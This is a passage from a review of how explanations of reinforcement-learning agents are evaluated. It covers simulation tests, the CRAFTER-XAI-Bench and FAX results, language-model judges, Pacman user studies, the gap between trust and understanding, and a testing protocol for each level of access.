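In a simulation test, a person reads the explanation and predicts what the agent will do in a new situation, and the tester compares the prediction with the policy's actual choice. The situation has to be new because most explanations mention the action they explain. The score also needs a baseline. If the robot turns right at 70 of 100 test junctions, someone who always answers "right" scores 70% without understanding the agent.

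Knowledge of the task can inflate an explanation's score too. Kim and colleagues tested explanations of three programs that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. A language model read each explanation and predicted which way a change in a person's data would move the program's output. Guessing would score about 0.5. The highest score, 0.74, went to explanations written by a language model that had no tools for examining the programs. That model could rely on common knowledge, such as the link between glucose and diabetes, because the programs had learned the same links. The researchers then retrained each program without its most important input. These explanations' score fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while explanations checked against the program stayed at about 0.7.

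### Three players with different rewards

Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to test explanations of three agents that play Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. They trained each agent with a different reward so that knowing how people play Crafter would be less useful for working out what a particular agent does. The Diamond Seeker earned more for diamond-related achievements, the Item Hoarder earned more for carrying more items, and the Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters.

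A language model, Qwen3-32B, explains the agents with the help of four tools:

- SHAP estimates Shapley values for the parts of the agent's input.
- MACE searches for a similar state in which the agent acts differently, and runs the policy to confirm that it does.
- HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method, picks out the five most important moments of the episode.
- State Editing changes any of 104 named features of the state and reports what the policy then does.

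MACE and State Editing report actions that the policy took, so their results are reliable but narrow. SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS cover more of the agent's behaviour, but their results may not match the reasons for its actions.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions ask why the agent did something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Eleven ask what it would do if something changed, ten ask when it would take a certain action, and ten ask about its plan. In FAX, the method Kim and colleagues propose, the language model drafts an answer, splits it into separate claims, and tests each doubtful claim with up to three runs of MACE or State Editing. It then removes or rewrites the claims that failed, and leaves out or hedges those it couldn't settle.

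To score an answer, Qwen3-32B derives five predictions from it. Each prediction consists of a claim, an edit to the state, and the action the agent should take after the edit. The benchmark makes each edit and runs the policy. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's action.

| How the explanation was made | When would it? | What if? | Plan | Why? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
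| Raw output of the tools, without State Editing | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Language model without tools | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Planned tool use, no checking | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Draft reconsidered but not tested | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Draft tested against the policy (FAX) | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

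Access to the tools barely helped until the language model used them to test its own claims. Asking it to reconsider the draft without running any tests made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from rewriting. The model's answers scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for fluency in every version, so a reader would have had little chance of noticing which ones were wrong. FAX used about 2.6 times as much text per question as the version without testing.

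The score of 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an explanation, because the evaluator can draw a wrong prediction from a true one. FAX also has an advantage in this test because its answers can include the results of edits it has already made, and the evaluator can turn such a result into a prediction that is bound to be right. In the diabetes, reoffending and credit tests, a prediction that copied an edit from the explanation counted 0.3 times as much as a normal one, but Kim and colleagues don't describe doing this for Crafter. They acknowledge that some explanations lead to easier tests than others, and suggest adding a fixed set of test states. They also didn't run a study with people, so the scores don't show whether anyone would understand the agents better.

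### A language model as the judge

CRAFTER-XAI-Bench uses a language model to propose predictions and the policy to check them. The score still depends on which language model is the evaluator. FAX scored 0.46 with a larger model but 0.28 with Qwen3-8B, though it scored higher than the methods it was compared with.

Having a language model mark the explanation directly takes less work, because the policy doesn't have to be run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared such marks with those of human experts. Language models also wrote the explanations, which were about an agent that lands a spacecraft. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) marked each explanation 0, 1 or 2 for soundness, meaning that it was right about how the agent's action affects the spacecraft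 and serves its goal, and the majority mark was used.

The judges ranked the models that had written the explanations much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.82 for soundness. They gave the same mark as the experts to 76% of individual explanations, but a judge that gave full marks to everything would have matched the experts on 75%, because the experts gave full marks to 148 of the 198. The judges identified about two-thirds of the 38 unsound explanations and only 1 of the 12 that the experts considered partly sound. When the researchers added more explanations with deliberate mistakes, the judges caught 80% of the unsound ones.

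Belouadah and colleagues found two causes of the judges' errors on partly sound explanations. An explanation could get full marks for a few correct, well-phrased statements even if it was vague about everything else. The judges also marked some harmless differences in wording as contradictions, such as "assists" versus "increases" rightward movement. This mostly disappeared when the judge and the writer came from the same family of models. These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do better.

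A sound explanation can describe the spacecraft correctly but still be wrong about the policy, and better judges wouldn't solve this more basic problem. Belouadah and colleagues also scored fidelity, which required the explanation to mention the features that an attribution method had ranked highest. This checks one explanation against another, so an explanation that repeats a wrong attribution will still get full marks.

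### Summaries and saliency maps in front of people

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand an agent better if they see well-chosen clips of its play, a saliency map, or both. They trained three Pacman agents. One was rewarded with the normal game score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one lost extra reward when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched short video summaries in one of four versions. The clips showed either typical moments or important and varied ones selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, with or without a green saliency map.

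In the first task, participants chose up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. In the second task, they saw two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better player.

| What people saw | Score for choosing objects | Better agent chosen |
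|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Important moments helped people choose the right objects, with or without saliency maps. They also helped people pick the better agent, though this improvement was significant only without the maps. The maps didn't significantly improve performance on either task, or satisfaction. With typical moments, the score for choosing objects fell by half when the maps were added. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvements, so their analysis doesn't show whether this fall could have been chance. The most encouraging result for the maps was that people who saw them with important moments wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (2.13 against 1.50), but this could also have been chance (p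 = 0.088).

Most participants who had the maps didn't mention them when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people misread the maps and thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. A map that accurately describes the network can therefore leave someone with a false belief about the agent.

The researchers also had to decide which answers were correct without knowing the networks' actual reasons. They based the correct answers largely on the agents' rewards, and they warn that an agent rewarded for power pills may not look at power pills the way a person would.

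### What people did and what they thought they understood

Towers and colleagues measured both in their study of four Pacman agents' goals, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. People saw the videos from training, the reward forecasts, saliency maps and one-sentence descriptions of the agent's next action. They rated their understanding of each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Goals identified | Average rating of understanding | Correct when "very confident" |
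|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situations from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the videos, although it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. The reward forecasts got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. People most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. If Towers and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that a sentence such as "the agent will move left" explains an agent's goal about as well as a video does.

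Results like these support Gyevnar and Towers's (2025) argument, in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, for measuring what people do. Ratings of satisfaction or understanding record opinions, which can depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to decide what an explanation is for and then test whether people can use it for that purpose. If the purpose is debugging, a study might ask participants to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or find a change that would make it act differently. If participants work alongside the agent, the study could measure how well the team does.

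Each of these tests has a weakness. Predicting the next action is easy to score, but it reveals little about a plan that takes a thousand steps. Goal identification requires training several agents with different rewards. A team may succeed without using the explanation, so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets none. They would still ask people for ratings, because people may ignore an explanation they dislike and because confidence that doesn't match accuracy is itself dangerous.

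Most papers in the field do neither. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers. The 2024 version found them in 16 of 74, according to Towers and colleagues. Milani and colleagues add that some of the studies measured only whether people believed an explanation was useful.

Researchers use the word "objective" in two ways. *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses it for measurements that involve no human judgement, such as how closely an explanation fits the model and how stable it is. It argues that people favour simple explanations, so relying too heavily on human judgement can reward persuasiveness. Gyevnar and Towers call a test objective if it records what participants do. The two kinds of measurement answer different questions, and a study can include both. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, for example, separately tested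 whether people could predict the agent, whether they were satisfied, and whether the influence values matched the agent's actions.

### How trust can rise without understanding

A fluent explanation can make an agent seem competent and its bad actions seem sensible, even when the explanation contains no information about the agent. People often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense, and participants in the search-and-rescue study didn't reliably notice invented facts.

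Suppose a building manager can accept or override the robot's planned routes, and 80 out of 100 routes are good. The manager might react to explanations in these ways:

| What the manager sees | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | All routes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| A plausible reason for every route | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95 |
| An explanation that exposes mistakes | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

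Both kinds of explanation increase trust. The plausible reasons increase it more, but with them the manager catches only 1 bad route instead of 10. A survey asking "do you trust the robot?" would probably favour the worse explanation. To detect this, a study has to include mistakes by the agent and measure separately how often people rely on it when it is right and when it is wrong. Huber and colleagues' second task was similar in that people earned the bonus only if they trusted the better agent.

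An explanation can also improve people's understanding of an agent without increasing their trust in it, as Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations did. That is a good result if the agent doesn't deserve more trust.

### A protocol for each level of access

With query access, a tester can check an explanation in five steps:

1. Write down what the explanation implies before running anything, including changes that should make no difference.
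2. Add at least one rival explanation and choose realistic scenes in which the two imply different actions.
3. Run the policy on these scenes, with the agent's usual processing and a suitable history. Repeat each run if the policy involves chance.
4. Give the explanation to people who haven't seen the results, and ask them to predict the agent's actions in further scenes. Include some in which the agent makes mistakes.
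5. Compare their accuracy with that of people who got no explanation.

Using more scenes in step 4 makes it harder to score well by guessing. If the robot turns left in half of the scenes, someone who guesses has a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 correct, but only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20.

A tester with open access should do all of this and also edit the network's internal numbers, comparing the effects with those of random changes of similar size, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player. If the explanation is text that the agent wrote before acting, the tester can edit that text too.

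A tester who can only observe the agent can build the explanation from earlier recordings and use it to predict the actions in later ones. People can take part in the same test. The rest of the protocol depends on whether the situations it requires happen to occur.

| Test | Observation only | Query | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict actions in recordings that the explainer hasn't used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
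| Measure whether the explanation helps people predict recorded actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change one thing in a scene and run the policy again | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that a counterfactual state changes the action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the scene the same and change the agent's history | No | Yes, if the tester can supply the history | Yes |
| Edit the policy's internal numbers | No | No | Yes |

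When the policy is private and the owner allows no queries, outsiders can't run the last four tests. FAX couldn't check its claims either, because both of its checking tools run the policy. The tenant can still check whether the explanation "it avoids wet floors" predicts the agent's turns next week.
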